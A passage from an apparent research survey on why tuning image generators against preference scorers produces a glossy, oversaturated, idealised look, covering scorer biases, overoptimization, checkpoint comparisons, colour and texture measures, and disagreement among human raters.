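Shen and colleagues write that tuning a generator against a scorer brings out that scorer's colour bias: reddish tones with HPSv2, purple with PickScore and overexposed areas with ImageReward. They call these biases known, but cite only the papers that introduced the scorers and give no measurements of colour. Their claim that scorers also favour smooth, undetailed pictures has better support, from Krea and from Ba and colleagues. However, when Ba and colleagues tested PickScore, they found no general bias against detail.

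*Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), which examined generators tuned to fill in missing parts of pictures, gives a partly different list. It found, again based on judgments by eye, that HPSv2 favoured bright light, vivid colours and rich detail, while PickScore favoured dim light, muted colours and little detail. The HPSv2 finding agrees with Xue's observation that HPSv2.1 makes pictures brighter and more detailed, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for smoothness.

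*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) measured how much colour varies from place to place within pictures made by a public version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned against PickScore. Tuning had reduced this variation to 55% of its original level. This fits the muted colours that *Follow-Your-Preference* describes, but it doesn't rule out a purple tint, because a tint spread evenly over the picture adds no variation.

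The colour change also contributed little to the score. When Meral and colleagues recoloured the original model's pictures to match the tuned model's colours, they recovered only 8% of the gain in PickScore. So the new colours seem mostly a by-product of whatever else the tuning changed.

*NormGuard* (2026) suggests how such by-products could arise. The paper tuned the same generator against PickScore in three ways, and the network's prediction at each step grew by 5% to 15%. It links this growth to stronger contrast, oversharpened edges and unnatural colour. The mechanism resembles the part of guidance that only scales up the network's estimate of the picture. One of the three methods was direct tuning on preference pairs, so the effect isn't limited to reinforcement learning.

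Newer preference scorers such as HPSv3 may still penalise strong colour too little. *Too Vivid to Be Real?* (2026) used a scorer of colour fidelity to correct guidance during sampling, which lowered saturation by 0.08 to 0.11 in three generators. When HPSv3 was used instead, the colours improved less and the pictures stayed slightly oversaturated.

The glossy look is bright and saturated, so HPSv2 is a plausible cause and PickScore a much weaker one. But the scorers do seem to share some biases that fit the look. For example, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found signs that preference-trained scorers give attractive faces higher scores.

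### What happens when training continues

Side effects like these appeared soon after reward tuning began. Of the two main approaches, one uses reinforcement learning, as in DDPO (2023), and the other uses the scorer's gradient, the direction of change that raises the score fastest, as in AlignProp (2023). *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the developers of DRaFT, which also uses the gradient, sometimes saw generators lose variety and take on visual patterns typical of the scorer. By 2024, other researchers had suggested that gradient methods exploit a scorer's errors more easily than reinforcement learning does. Shen's results give this little support, because ReFL, which uses the gradient, lost about as much realism as DanceGRPO, which doesn't.

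In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned FLUX.1 [dev] against HPSv2 with Flow-GRPO, a method similar to DanceGRPO. The score kept rising, but around step 160 the pictures became severely oversaturated. When they trained against UnifiedReward instead, the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. They judged both changes by eye and didn't measure saturation.

They measured whether the generator still followed requests for a particular visual style, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Tuning against HPSv2 lowered the score from 83.9% to 75.2%, while tuning against UnifiedReward raised it to 86.1%. The HPSv2 version had evidently become worse at leaving its own style when asked, much like the DanceFlux model that Guo and colleagues tested.

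Wang and colleagues blame the way these methods turn scores into training signals. For each picture i in a group made from one prompt, the signal is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If four pictures score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303, their training signals are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, exactly the same as if they had scored 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. So when the pictures in a group are otherwise equally good, a tiny bonus for saturation can receive as much weight as a large difference in quality would.

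They replaced each picture's score with the share of the other pictures in its group that it beat. This greatly reduced the dark drift, even though they still used UnifiedReward to pick the winner of each comparison. But their explanation can't be complete, because the four pictures above would win none, a third, two thirds and all of their comparisons, and the same formula turns those shares into the same four signals. The change may have helped for another reason, such as limiting the influence of a picture with an unusually high score.

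Generators can also fail in other ways late in training. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes one that, by step 780, was adding people nobody had asked for and drifting towards an animated style. A penalty for moving away from the starting model delayed the problem. *DeRaDiff* (2026) compares versions of the generator SDXL tuned with different penalty strengths (β), and describes drastic changes in contrast, vibrancy and colour when the penalty is weak. It uses the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ. Measured from the pictures made at β = 2000, the distance was 61.6 at β = 500 and 73.0 at β = 250. The amplification formula also predicts larger changes at weaker penalties, although this measure doesn't separate gloss from other differences.

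These collapses show that overoptimization happens in image generation, but they probably don't directly explain the glossy look of commercial images, because a company would notice severe oversaturation before releasing a model. A company might more plausibly miss or accept the lighter changes that Shen and colleagues found.

### Why stronger generators lose more

Hong and colleagues tuned two sizes of Janus-Pro, an open image generator, against HPS and had GPT-4o grade the results. Aesthetics scores rose from 0.379 to 0.612 on the small model and from 0.553 to 0.653 on the large one. Realism rose on the small model but fell on the large one. In Xue's experiments, scores on the object test likewise rose for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, and fell for the much stronger FLUX.

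| Generator | Measure | Before | After tuning against HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B | Realism | 0.355 | 0.452 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | Realism | 0.547 | 0.475 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Correct objects | 0.421 | 0.521 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | Correct objects | 0.659 | 0.561 |

In both pairs, tuning moved the weak and the strong generator towards similar results. A weak generator makes many mistakes that the scorer can detect, so a higher score usually means a better picture. A strong generator makes fewer, so more of the remaining gain in score has to come from features such as colour. If this is right, a scorer that once improved generators could begin to harm them as they get better, unless the scorer improves too.

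Four models aren't enough to establish this. Realism here also covers distorted objects and extra limbs, which Hong and colleagues saw under every reward they tried. On 202 pairs of pictures, HPS scored the one without such mistakes higher only 53% of the time. When they added a reward for avoiding visible mistakes, the large model's realism rose to 0.661 and its aesthetic grade fell from 0.653 to 0.582. They attribute the lower aesthetic grades to less exaggerated colour, which suggests that GPT-4o may also give higher grades to strong colour.

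Some of these losses also occur without preference scores. *GDRO* (2026) reports that FLUX lost most of its fine detail when researchers rewarded it only for legible text or for the right objects. A generator can earn such rewards with large letters or clear shapes, and it isn't penalized for losing texture. Smooth surfaces may therefore be a general risk of reinforcement learning, while oversaturation may be more specific to scorers like HPSv2.

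Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, tried to improve realism separately from aesthetic appeal. They point out that developers use human preferences partly to get realistic, well-formed objects, which the training photographs already contain, but preference scores also reward aesthetic appeal. So they first trained a network to tell real photographs from the generator's pictures and used its output as the reward for training the generator. When they then tuned the resulting generators on preferences, they got a better trade-off between preference score and fidelity, with less oversaturation and excessive brightness.

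### Whether people like the tuned pictures less

The human evaluations conflict, and each team's result favoured its own method. In Xue's test on 240 prompts, human artists consistently preferred the tuned FLUX, the opposite of Shen's result. Xue and colleagues don't specify whether the artists saw the oily version or the one that also used CLIP, and the choice of version could explain much of the disagreement. Shen's annotators also had a different task, because they worked from a list of faults that described gloss.

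Meral and colleagues had less reason to favour either side. They froze the original generator and added a fixed set of numbers to its internal signals, the same for every prompt. This reproduced 90% to 96% of the score gains that tuning had given six image models. For the model tuned against PickScore, 25 raters compared pictures for 50 prompts. They preferred the adjusted generator's pictures in 64% of comparisons with the original and 51% of comparisons with the tuned model, so they seem to have liked the tuned pictures better than the untuned ones.

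After tuning, people favoured the individual pictures by a moderate margin, but pictures made from the same prompt varied only about half as much. This is close to what amplified preference predicts. One fixed adjustment works for every prompt, which also fits the idea of a house style. But a similar adjustment enabled the generator to spell requested text, so a uniform change inside the network doesn't have to produce a uniform style. The raters' preference also isn't evidence that people like saturation, since tuning against PickScore made colours less varied.

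Light tuning can make pictures look less real to trained observers, but nobody has clearly shown that ordinary raters then like them less. The researchers report that long training ruins pictures, but their experiments didn't collect ratings at each stage of the collapse. A test like Gao's would involve saving the generator at many points during training and having the same kind of raters compare each version's pictures with the original's.

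All these experiments use public scorers, but their tuning methods are closer to commercial practice. Xue and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that production models mostly relied on ReFL and direct tuning on preference pairs, and ReFL was among the methods that made FLUX's images less realistic in Shen's study.

Before tuning with DanceGRPO, 8% of FLUX's grades for realism were excellent, and the tuning removed about a third of those. Most of the shortfall in realism therefore existed before this tuning. It could come from earlier preference tuning, the built-in guidance, polished training data, or all three.

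## How models compare before and after preference tuning

Shen and colleagues started from a finished generator, so their experiment can't show when FLUX became glossy. To find that out, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. If a copy saved just before preference tuning already makes glossy pictures, preference tuning added to the look but didn't create it. Krea has described what it saw at successive stages of one model, and several developers have released an earlier and a later version of the same generator.

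### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should give every checkpoint the same prompts, with any prompt rewriter switched off. Most prompts should leave the style open, because the glossy look is what appears by default. But Lee and colleagues trained Krea 2 mainly on long captions, and a base model trained that way may handle a five-word prompt badly for reasons unrelated to style. Researchers should therefore also write longer prompts for some of the same scenes, using neutral words.

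Researchers should also use the same seeds for each checkpoint. A seed is the number that fixes the random noise a picture starts from. Closely related checkpoints often turn the same noise into similar compositions, so researchers can compare two versions of nearly the same face. Pairing the pictures also reduces the influence of chance. If the difference between paired pictures on some measure has a standard deviation of 15 points, 200 pairs give the average difference a standard error of 15/√200, or about 1.1 points.

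Matching the guidance is harder. Lee and colleagues ran Krea 2's reinforcement learning without guidance and found that the unguided pictures soon came much closer to guided ones. The tuning had evidently taken over part of guidance's job. The apparent effect of tuning may then depend on the guidance setting, as in this invented example of average colourfulness scores:

| | Guidance off | Guidance on |
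|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 30 | 44 |
| After preference tuning | 42 | 47 |

Tuning adds 12 points with guidance off but only 3 with it on. Someone who compared the unguided base model with the guided tuned model would see a 17-point rise and might blame tuning for all of it, although guidance alone could have added 14 points. Researchers should report scores for both models with and without guidance.

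With a checkpoint from each stage, and real photographs as a reference, they could trace where the look enters:

| Pictures to compare | What the difference mainly reflects |
|---|---|
| Training photographs and unguided pictures from the base model | What the network gained or lost in learning from the data |
| Unguided and guided pictures from the base model | Guidance |
| Base model and fine-tuned model, at equal guidance | Supervised fine-tuning |
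| Fine-tuned model and preference-tuned model, at equal guidance | Preference tuning |
| Guided pictures from the tuned model and pictures from its faster copy | Distillation |

Lost texture can also come from the autoencoder, a separate network that compresses images for the generator and restores the full picture at the end. Lee and colleagues found that the errors of an autoencoder that shrinks images up to 32 times in each direction put a hard limit on how much fine detail the generator could produce. Researchers can check for this loss by encoding and decoding real photographs, since any smoothing that results is unrelated to human preferences.

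### Measuring colour, texture and blur

In 2003 David Hasler and Sabine Süsstrunk proposed a measure of colourfulness that needs only a picture's pixel values. For a pixel with red, green and blue values R, G and B, each between 0 and 255, it uses two differences:

rg = R − G

yb = ½(R + G) − B

The first is positive for reddish pixels and negative for greenish ones. The second is positive for yellowish pixels and negative for bluish ones. Both are zero for grey. If μ is the average of a difference over the whole picture and σ is its standard deviation, the colourfulness is

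M = √(σ_rg² + σ_yb²) + 0.3·√(μ_rg² + μ_yb²)

The first term measures how much the colour varies within the picture, and the second how far the average colour is from grey.

M is poor at detecting colour casts because its second term has a weight of only 0.3. A picture that is half dusky pink (140, 100, 120) and half dull green (100, 140, 120) has an M of 40, since rg is 40 in one half and −40 in the other, and yb is zero throughout. A picture filled with tan (200, 160, 110) has a stronger colour, but its M is only about 24. The average of yb alone is a better measure of a tint like the yellow of GPT-Image-1.

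M also rises when a picture only gets brighter. Multiplying every pixel value by 1.2 raises M by 20%, provided no value goes above 255. Average saturation stays the same if each pixel's saturation is defined as one minus the ratio of its smallest colour value to its largest, because the 1.2 cancels out. Reporting both measures would help distinguish stronger colour from higher brightness.

The Laplacian offers a simple way to measure fine texture. At each pixel, it adds the brightness of the four neighbouring pixels and subtracts four times the pixel's own brightness. The result is zero on a flat or evenly shaded surface and far from zero around pores, hairs and film grain. The variance of these results over a patch of skin measures how rough the patch is. If the skin is evenly shaded apart from grain that varies independently from pixel to pixel with standard deviation s, the variance is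 4s² + 16s², or 20s². Smoothing that reduces s from 2 brightness levels to 1 therefore cuts the variance from 80 to 20.

A 20% increase in contrast also raises this measure by 44%, so researchers should match the pictures' overall contrast before comparing them. Any fine pattern raises it too, including noise and artifacts that no camera would record. A higher value is therefore not always an improvement, so someone still has to check the skin by eye.

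Background blur lowers the ratio of texture in the background to texture on the subject. Measuring this ratio requires a program that separates the two. The prompts should name detailed backgrounds, such as a market stall, because a bare wall gives a low ratio even in perfect focus. If tuning smooths the subject's face, the ratio rises even though the background hasn't changed, so the comparison should report both texture values as well as the ratio. Dramatic light and idealised faces have no equally simple measure, so people would have to compare the pictures for those qualities without knowing which checkpoint made them.

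### Krea 2 from pretraining to the finished model

Lee and colleagues published their account of Krea 2 in June 2026. It describes the side effects they saw at several stages but gives no colour or texture measurements.

The team pretrained the model on images 256 pixels across, then 512, then 1,024, and used most of the computing power on the smaller sizes. Pores and film grain mostly vanish at 256 pixels, so the model did much of its learning from pictures without them. The team also used a Laplacian-based filter to remove images with extreme textures and noise patterns, and filtered out images too complex to represent well at low resolution. They did this for technical reasons, not to make the pictures prettier, but such filters could also remove some grainy photographs and busy street scenes, and tilt the model towards smooth surfaces before any preference tuning.

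A default style can come from data alone. During pretraining, for example, the model tended to make flat-coloured backgrounds and odd borders. To address this, Lee and colleagues removed the kinds of training image that encouraged it, which they identified partly by measuring how varied the colours were.

In midtraining, the team chose image sources for their quality and range of styles. Human taste therefore already had some influence, although they hadn't yet trained the model on people's choices between pictures.

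The team next did supervised fine-tuning on a small set of "highly aesthetic images", training separate versions for different kinds of picture and then merging them. This stage reduced the early saturation and texture problems.

Preference tuning on pairs had two parts. The first used automatically produced preference pairs, most of which included at least one picture from the model itself. The second used only choices made by Krea's staff, who knew the model's strengths and quirks. Late in training, tuning on pairs led to high-frequency artifacts, which are unwanted patterns at a very fine scale. Lee and colleagues changed the training rule to reduce the drift that caused them.

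These artifacts are nearly the opposite of waxy skin and would probably raise a texture measure like the Laplacian. The higher score could be mistaken for a sign that preference tuning had made skin more natural when it had damaged the picture.

In the reinforcement learning that followed, the aesthetic reward had the most influence. When the team rewarded only aesthetics and prompt-following, the model learned to make pictures that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs, so they added the reward for avoiding structural errors. They don't report that reinforcement learning brought back the strong colour, or that they checked for it.

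The prompt rewriter tends to settle into one style, which supports the idea that tuning can turn a preferred style into the default. A before-and-after test of the image model alone would therefore miss the rewriter's effect on the images users see.

### What the early saturation says about overoptimization

Krea 2's strong colour appeared before preference tuning, when aesthetic scores had been used only to remove very poor images from the training data. This doesn't fit a simple overoptimization account, in which the base model makes ordinary-looking pictures and tuning against preference scores makes them glossy. Overoptimizing a reward model can't explain the colour problem, because it existed before the reward model was used for training.

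How fine-tuning on attractive pictures changed a model probably depended on who chose the pictures. Krea wanted to avoid the glossy look, whereas Meta asked its annotators for vibrant colours.

But the account covers only part of the glossy look. Lee and colleagues don't mention shallow focus, dramatic light or idealised faces in the early checkpoints. "Texture issues" could mean waxy surfaces, but also harsh or noisy ones. The guidance setting for the early pictures is unknown.

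A base model can also be highly saturated without having a uniform style. Krea describes the open base version of Krea 2 as diverse and highly malleable. Tuning such a model might make its pictures more alike without changing their average colour. Meral and colleagues found that tuning roughly halved the variety among pictures from the same prompt. Users may recognise a generator's style more from its repetition across pictures than from the colour of any one picture. Researchers should therefore measure how much pictures differ as well as how glossy they are on average.

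Preference tuning can still have a strong effect on a model that was already glossy. Ideal tuning multiplies the odds of a glossy picture by the same factor whatever the starting odds. A factor of 7.4 would raise a glossy share of 20% to 65%, a gain of 45 percentage points, but would raise a share of 80% to 97%, a gain of only 17. Comparing odds instead of percentages avoids underestimating the effect of tuning on a model that was glossy to begin with.

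Two of Krea's models suggest that later training stages matter. Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Large* describes that version as having "softer post-training" than Krea 2 Medium and producing rawer, more textured pictures, with particular strength in motion blur, grain and low dynamic range. This would fit with heavier tuning removing roughness. But Large is also more than twice the size of Medium, and the two may use different autoencoders, because Lee and colleagues switched to a newer one for their larger models. Either difference could affect texture.

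Krea has since released Krea 3, which gen-ai.news' *Krea launched Krea 3 for fast and precise image editing* (2026) dates to 15 October. Krea has a technical report on this model too, which covers preference tuning and reinforcement learning. But Krea 3 edits existing pictures, so much of the colour and texture in its output comes from the user's picture. Its checkpoints would be better suited to testing whether tuning makes a model add gloss to a plain photograph when it is asked to change something else.

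### Pairs of models that outsiders can compare

FLUX.1 can be compared using flux-dev-raw, the untuned model that Black Forest Labs supplied to Krea, and FLUX.1 [dev], the version known for plastic skin. Krea's 2025 report on FLUX.1 Krea described flux-dev-raw as free of the AI look and able to make a wide range of pictures, though well below finished models in quality. This suggests that FLUX acquired most of its gloss after pretraining, and it is better evidence for the tuning explanation than anything in the Krea 2 account.

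Krea's description of flux-dev-raw also weakens the case that guidance caused the gloss in FLUX. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* notes that the raw model was already guidance-distilled. If built-in guidance were enough to cause the full look, flux-dev-raw should have had it too. But FLUX.1 [dev] could have had stronger guidance built in, and Krea's description is a judgment by eye from a company with a product to promote. Even if the description is right, it doesn't show whether the gloss came from preference tuning, supervised fine-tuning or other changes Black Forest Labs made before release.

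The Krea 2 pair is more accessible because anyone can download both Krea 2 Raw and the finished Krea 2 Turbo. Krea describes Raw as the model before further post-training and fine-tuning, and elsewhere on the same page calls it "midtrain". Raw should therefore be the same as, or close to, one of the early checkpoints in which Lee and colleagues saw high saturation, so outsiders can use it to check that observation.

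Such a check should begin with Raw alone. If its unguided pictures are already more saturated than comparable photographs, guidance can't be the whole cause. If saturation is normal without guidance and rises as guidance increases, guidance is the more likely cause. Krea advises against using Raw to make finished pictures, so some of its pictures will have visible faults, and researchers would have to make sure they didn't mistake noise in those pictures for natural texture.

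Comparing Raw with Turbo is less informative because Krea applied supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation between the two. The recommended settings also differ, with 52 steps and a guidance value of 3.5 for Raw, and 8 steps with guidance off for Turbo. Turbo can make pictures up to about 2,000 pixels across, twice Raw's limit, which alone would change any measure of texture per pixel. Researchers can set both to 1,024 pixels, but they can't remove the distillation from Turbo. Even if Turbo turned out less saturated than Raw, preference tuning might have raised saturation a little while fine-tuning lowered it by more.

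Programs can also define guidance values differently. Guidance is off at 0 in Krea's software but at w = 1 in the usual formula, so copying a setting of 3.5 from one program to another may not give the same strength.

Calling Krea 2 Raw a "base" model can also mislead. Krea's software page describes it as a pretrained checkpoint, and it hasn't been through preference tuning. But if Raw is the midtrained model, it has already learned from sources that the team chose for style and quality.

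Black Forest Labs released a newer pair of models in October 2026. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announces a base model for fine-tuning and a distilled one for speed. The phrase "base model for fine-tuning" describes a purpose, so it could also apply to a model that has already had some tuning. Researchers would need to know which stages separate the two models before using them to test the effect of preference tuning. Z-Image, an open generator from Alibaba, raises a similar difficulty because its Turbo version is a distilled model that runs in a few steps.

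The cleanest of these pairs is an older one from researchers at Salesforce, who trained SDXL further on the user choices in Pick-a-Pic. They used Diffusion-DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. They didn't distil the result, so both versions can run with the same seeds, number of steps and guidance, and differences between their pictures should come from the preference training. The researchers credited the tuned model with vivid colours and dramatic lighting, both part of the glossy look, and presented these as improvements.

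Li and colleagues found that SDXL had difficulty producing vivid pictures because of its noise schedule. The added colour after preference tuning might therefore have corrected a dull base model rather than pushed a normal one too far. To find out which, researchers would need to compare pictures from the base and tuned models with real photographs of similar scenes.

Meral and colleagues measured a drop in colour variation after tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against PickScore. This drop would mainly lower the first term of the colourfulness measure M, so the tuned pictures would probably count as less colourful. If both comparisons hold up, preference tuning can make pictures more or less colourful, depending on the starting model and the preferences used.

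OpenAI, Google and Midjourney don't release base models, so outsiders can't compare the products most people use with their versions before preference tuning. Midjourney's raw mode and DALL·E 3's "natural" setting aren't substitutes for base models, because a heavily tuned model can also produce a plainer style. Among the open models, Krea 2 had strong colour before preference tuning, while FLUX's glossy product came from a base model that apparently lacked the look. An explanation based on either model may be wrong for ChatGPT or Midjourney.

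## Whether quick choices between images show what users want

Comparing versions of a generator can show when it became glossy, but not whether anyone wanted the gloss. To learn what users want, developers mostly rely on quick comparisons, in which a rater sees two pictures made from someone else's prompt, picks one and moves on. A user may put a picture on a website, hang it on a wall, or see dozens more from the same generator that week. Raters and users may therefore want different pictures, which is the rater–user gap.

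### What raters respond to

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) examined which qualities correlate with an overall choice between images. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of pictures from 14 open generators. For each pair, one rater chose the better picture overall and the better one on aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, style and whether it showed the right objects. Aesthetics correlated strongly with the overall choice, as did every other quality except showing the right objects.

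Raters may therefore forgive a missing object in an attractive picture. But the same person gave all seven judgments, and someone who liked a picture overall may have rated its other qualities higher as a result. Also, if both generators usually drew the right objects, few choices could have depended on missing ones. Using AI researchers as raters probably matters less, because college students who rated part of the set gave similar answers, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.88.

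A stronger test would show people pictures that differ in attractiveness but not in quality. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett's *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports an attempt at this with faces. The team recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces, which they believed were all generated, but two faces in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by aesthetic preference. Afterwards they rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

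The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set. Since neither was generated, a rater looking for generation errors had little reason to favour the more attractive face. But participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether they were asked about fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger for aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). Faces that seemed trustworthy also ranked higher, though the evidence for this was weaker. Familiar faces did not rank higher.

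Participants rated the faces for attractiveness after ranking them, so someone who had ranked a face first may have called it attractive to be consistent. Ratings from a separate group would have avoided this problem. The photographs may also have differed in quality. Mannering and colleagues checked that none of them carried the collection's "blurry" label, but didn't match them for lighting, sharpness or retouching. If the more attractive celebrities also had more polished portraits, participants may have responded partly to the gloss.

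The effect of the wording matters because annotators answered different questions for different preference datasets. A developer who treats the datasets as interchangeable records of "human preference" mixes those answers together. Pick-a-Pic told people to click the image they personally preferred. HPSv2's instructions combined aesthetic appeal, match with the prompt and image quality, while ImageReward's annotators ranked images by match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness.

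### How the preference for attractive faces spreads

Leaderboards such as Arena use the same kind of choice to rank generators. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate a leaderboard in which photographs of real faces competed against generated faces. When the researchers picked the less attractive real faces and the more attractive generated ones, the generated faces led by about 124 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. When they reversed the selection, the real faces led by only about 12 points.

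The gap in attractiveness was 34 points in the first match and 10 in the second, so the two results aren't symmetrical. A straight line through them would put the generated faces about 19 Elo points ahead at equal attractiveness. On that rough estimate, attractiveness accounts for about 105 of the 124 points.

The simulation also exaggerates what happens on a real leaderboard. The team selected the faces using the same participants' attractiveness ratings, which created a larger difference on one quality than real generators usually show. Most prompts on a real leaderboard don't ask for a face. Mannering and colleagues present the result as a weakness that a developer could exploit, not as a measurement of Arena.

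Preference-trained scorers seem to have learned the same taste. To test this, the team used an editing network to change 40 facial attributes, such as pale skin and narrow eyes, one at a time in 100 CelebA-HQ photographs, producing 16,000 edited pictures. They then calculated how each scorer's ratings correlated with the strength of each edit. "Attractive" had the strongest correlation for four of the five preference-trained scorers: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward the correlation was 0.30, and three other attributes had stronger correlations.

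CLIP and LAION-Aesthetics didn't favour attractiveness in this way. Several of the preference-trained scorers started from CLIP, so they probably learned to favour it from people's choices. ImageReward's instructions put the least weight on personal taste, which might explain why it was least affected. The edits could have changed other things besides attractiveness, but HPSv3 also gave higher scores to attractive faces in unedited photographs. The correlation was 0.35, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in those scores.

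The team tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 against one of these scorers, HPSv2.1, and a smaller face generator against another, PickScore. As tuning went on, both generators' faces scored higher for attractiveness on a network trained on people's ratings of real faces. The faces also became younger and more often female.

In a further test, the team adjusted only the generators' starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face". Before the adjustment, images from a generator called PixArt-α matched the prompt, with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 rounds, the average was 0.87 and the images no longer matched the prompt, but their HPSv2.1 score had risen from 0.284 to 0.348. A user who wanted an ordinary face for a crime drama would have got a worse image with a higher score.

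### How far the result applies to gloss

The experiment is directly relevant to idealised faces, which are part of the glossy look, and may also be relevant to waxy skin. Mannering and colleagues compared an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an unattractive one from GPT Image 2. The Stable Diffusion face had misshapen irises, odd teeth and skin that was too smooth, but four preference-trained scorers all rated it higher. This shows that attractiveness can outweigh waxy skin in a score, but the team chose the pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

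The experiment doesn't test strong colour, dramatic light or blurred backgrounds. People's preference for attractive faces may be much stronger than any preference for shallow focus, so the 124-point lead can't be used to estimate the effect of gloss in general. The way people answer may still carry over. When asked which picture has higher quality, raters seem to choose partly by which one they like looking at.

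Researchers could test whether gloss affects judgments of fidelity as well as preference by making a glossier version of each of a set of ordinary photographs. They would tell participants that all the pictures were generated, then ask some about fidelity and others about preference. If people also rated the glossy versions higher for fidelity, developers would have to doubt any rating of "quality" that rewards gloss. If people favored gloss only when asked what they liked, better instructions could separate fidelity ratings from preferences.

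### Choosing one picture and living with many

Even raters who answer honestly and carefully may prefer the brighter picture in every pair and still not want every picture to be that bright, as the comparison with televisions on a shop wall suggests.

This can make a leaderboard misleading. Suppose 55% of users always want glossy pictures and 45% always want plain ones. One generator makes only glossy pictures, and another makes glossy and plain ones equally often. Leaderboard visitors compare one picture from each generator. Half the time, both pictures are glossy and the votes split evenly. The other half, the glossy picture wins 55% of the votes. The all-glossy generator therefore wins 52.5% overall, a lead of about 17 Elo points.

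If users generate four pictures at a time and keep the best, about 94% of them get at least one picture in the style they want from the mixed generator, compared with only 55% from the all-glossy one. The all-glossy generator serves fewer users but ranks higher on the leaderboard, even though every vote was a true preference.

Gwern made a similar point after rating 5,445 image pairs for Midjourney's personalization in about a week, and suggested that developers optimise for the best picture in a batch instead of the average one. Gwern found that it took deliberate effort not to reward glossy, well-made but repetitive images, and that this got harder after many ratings. If tired raters fall back on gloss, as this suggests, a company that asks for more ratings per person may get glossier data.

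Gwern disliked the Midjourney look before starting to rate images, and many pairs, such as a swimsuit photograph and an abstract painting, were too different to compare carefully. Another user replied that about 2,000 ratings of mostly poor images had somehow captured some of their key tastes. The television comparison is an analogy and Gwern's report comes from one unusually critical rater, so neither measures how common the problem is. Mannering and colleagues report that participants who took longer over the survey showed less preference for attractive faces, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant.

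### When raters disagree

Raters often disagree about which picture is better. In Xu, Liu and colleagues' *ImageReward* (2023), two trained annotators chose the same picture 65.3% of the time and two of the researchers 71.2%, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random.

If a share p of raters choose picture A and the rest choose B, two random raters agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

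Two annotators would agree 65.3% of the time if about 78% of annotators preferred one image and 22% the other. A scorer that always picked the majority's choice would therefore match an individual annotator at most about 78% of the time. ImageReward matched annotators 65.3% of the time, as often as they matched each other.

How often raters agree depends on how the pictures differ. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared pictures from prompts that mostly tested objects, text and similar content. Excluding ties, which removes some of the hardest pairs, two annotators agreed 83.8% of the time. *ATune* (2026) describes a system for retouching photographs, where both pictures show the same scene and differences in colour and tone matter more. In that study, a single rater matched the majority of the others only 67.3% of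 the time, also excluding ties. These figures aren't fully comparable, but they fit the idea that people agree more about whether a picture is correct than about its style.

Low agreement can mean that every rater is unsure and chooses picture A with a probability of 78%, or that 78% of raters firmly prefer A and 22% firmly prefer B. Both cases produce the same data, so a reward model learns the same score difference from them. Yet tuning towards A does little harm in the first case but takes away what 22% of people want in the second.

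Asking the same raters again later would distinguish unsure raters from firm ones. Unsure raters would repeat their choice only about 65% of the time, while firm raters would nearly always repeat theirs. Such checks are rare, but *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) includes one for a single rater, whose judgments were reasonably coherent over time but varied somewhat. One rater is too few to tell whether preferences for gloss last.

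Averaging raters' choices works well when they share a standard and make independent mistakes. The majority choice of Xu and colleagues' annotators matched a researcher's choice 73.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a single annotator. Averaging works badly when raters have firm but different tastes, as Krea's researchers complained. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) makes a similar objection to general scorers and proposes a scorer that adapts its criteria to each user.

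Developers can also remove disagreement before training. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) report in *HPSv3* an average "convergence" among annotators of 59.9% for HPSv2's data and 76.5% for their own, and present the higher figure as a sign of quality. Part of the rise may come from how they chose annotators and pairs. Twenty professional artists first judged a set of test pairs, and new annotators then had to match the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 of these pairs. This test screens out careful people with unusual taste as well as careless people. Someone who agreed with the artists 80% of the time would have about a 63% chance of passing, while someone who agreed 65% of the time would have about a 12% chance.

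Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, and for training Ma and colleagues kept only pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators. This kind of filter can exaggerate a slight preference. Suppose, in a simplified case, that people choose the glossy picture 55% of the time, nine annotators judge each pair, and the developer keeps only unanimous pairs. The chance that all nine choose the glossy picture is 0.55⁹, or about 0.46%, and the chance that all nine choose the plain one is 0.45⁹, or about 0.08%. The glossy picture therefore wins about 86% of the remaining pairs, and a reward model trained on them learns a much stronger preference than people have.

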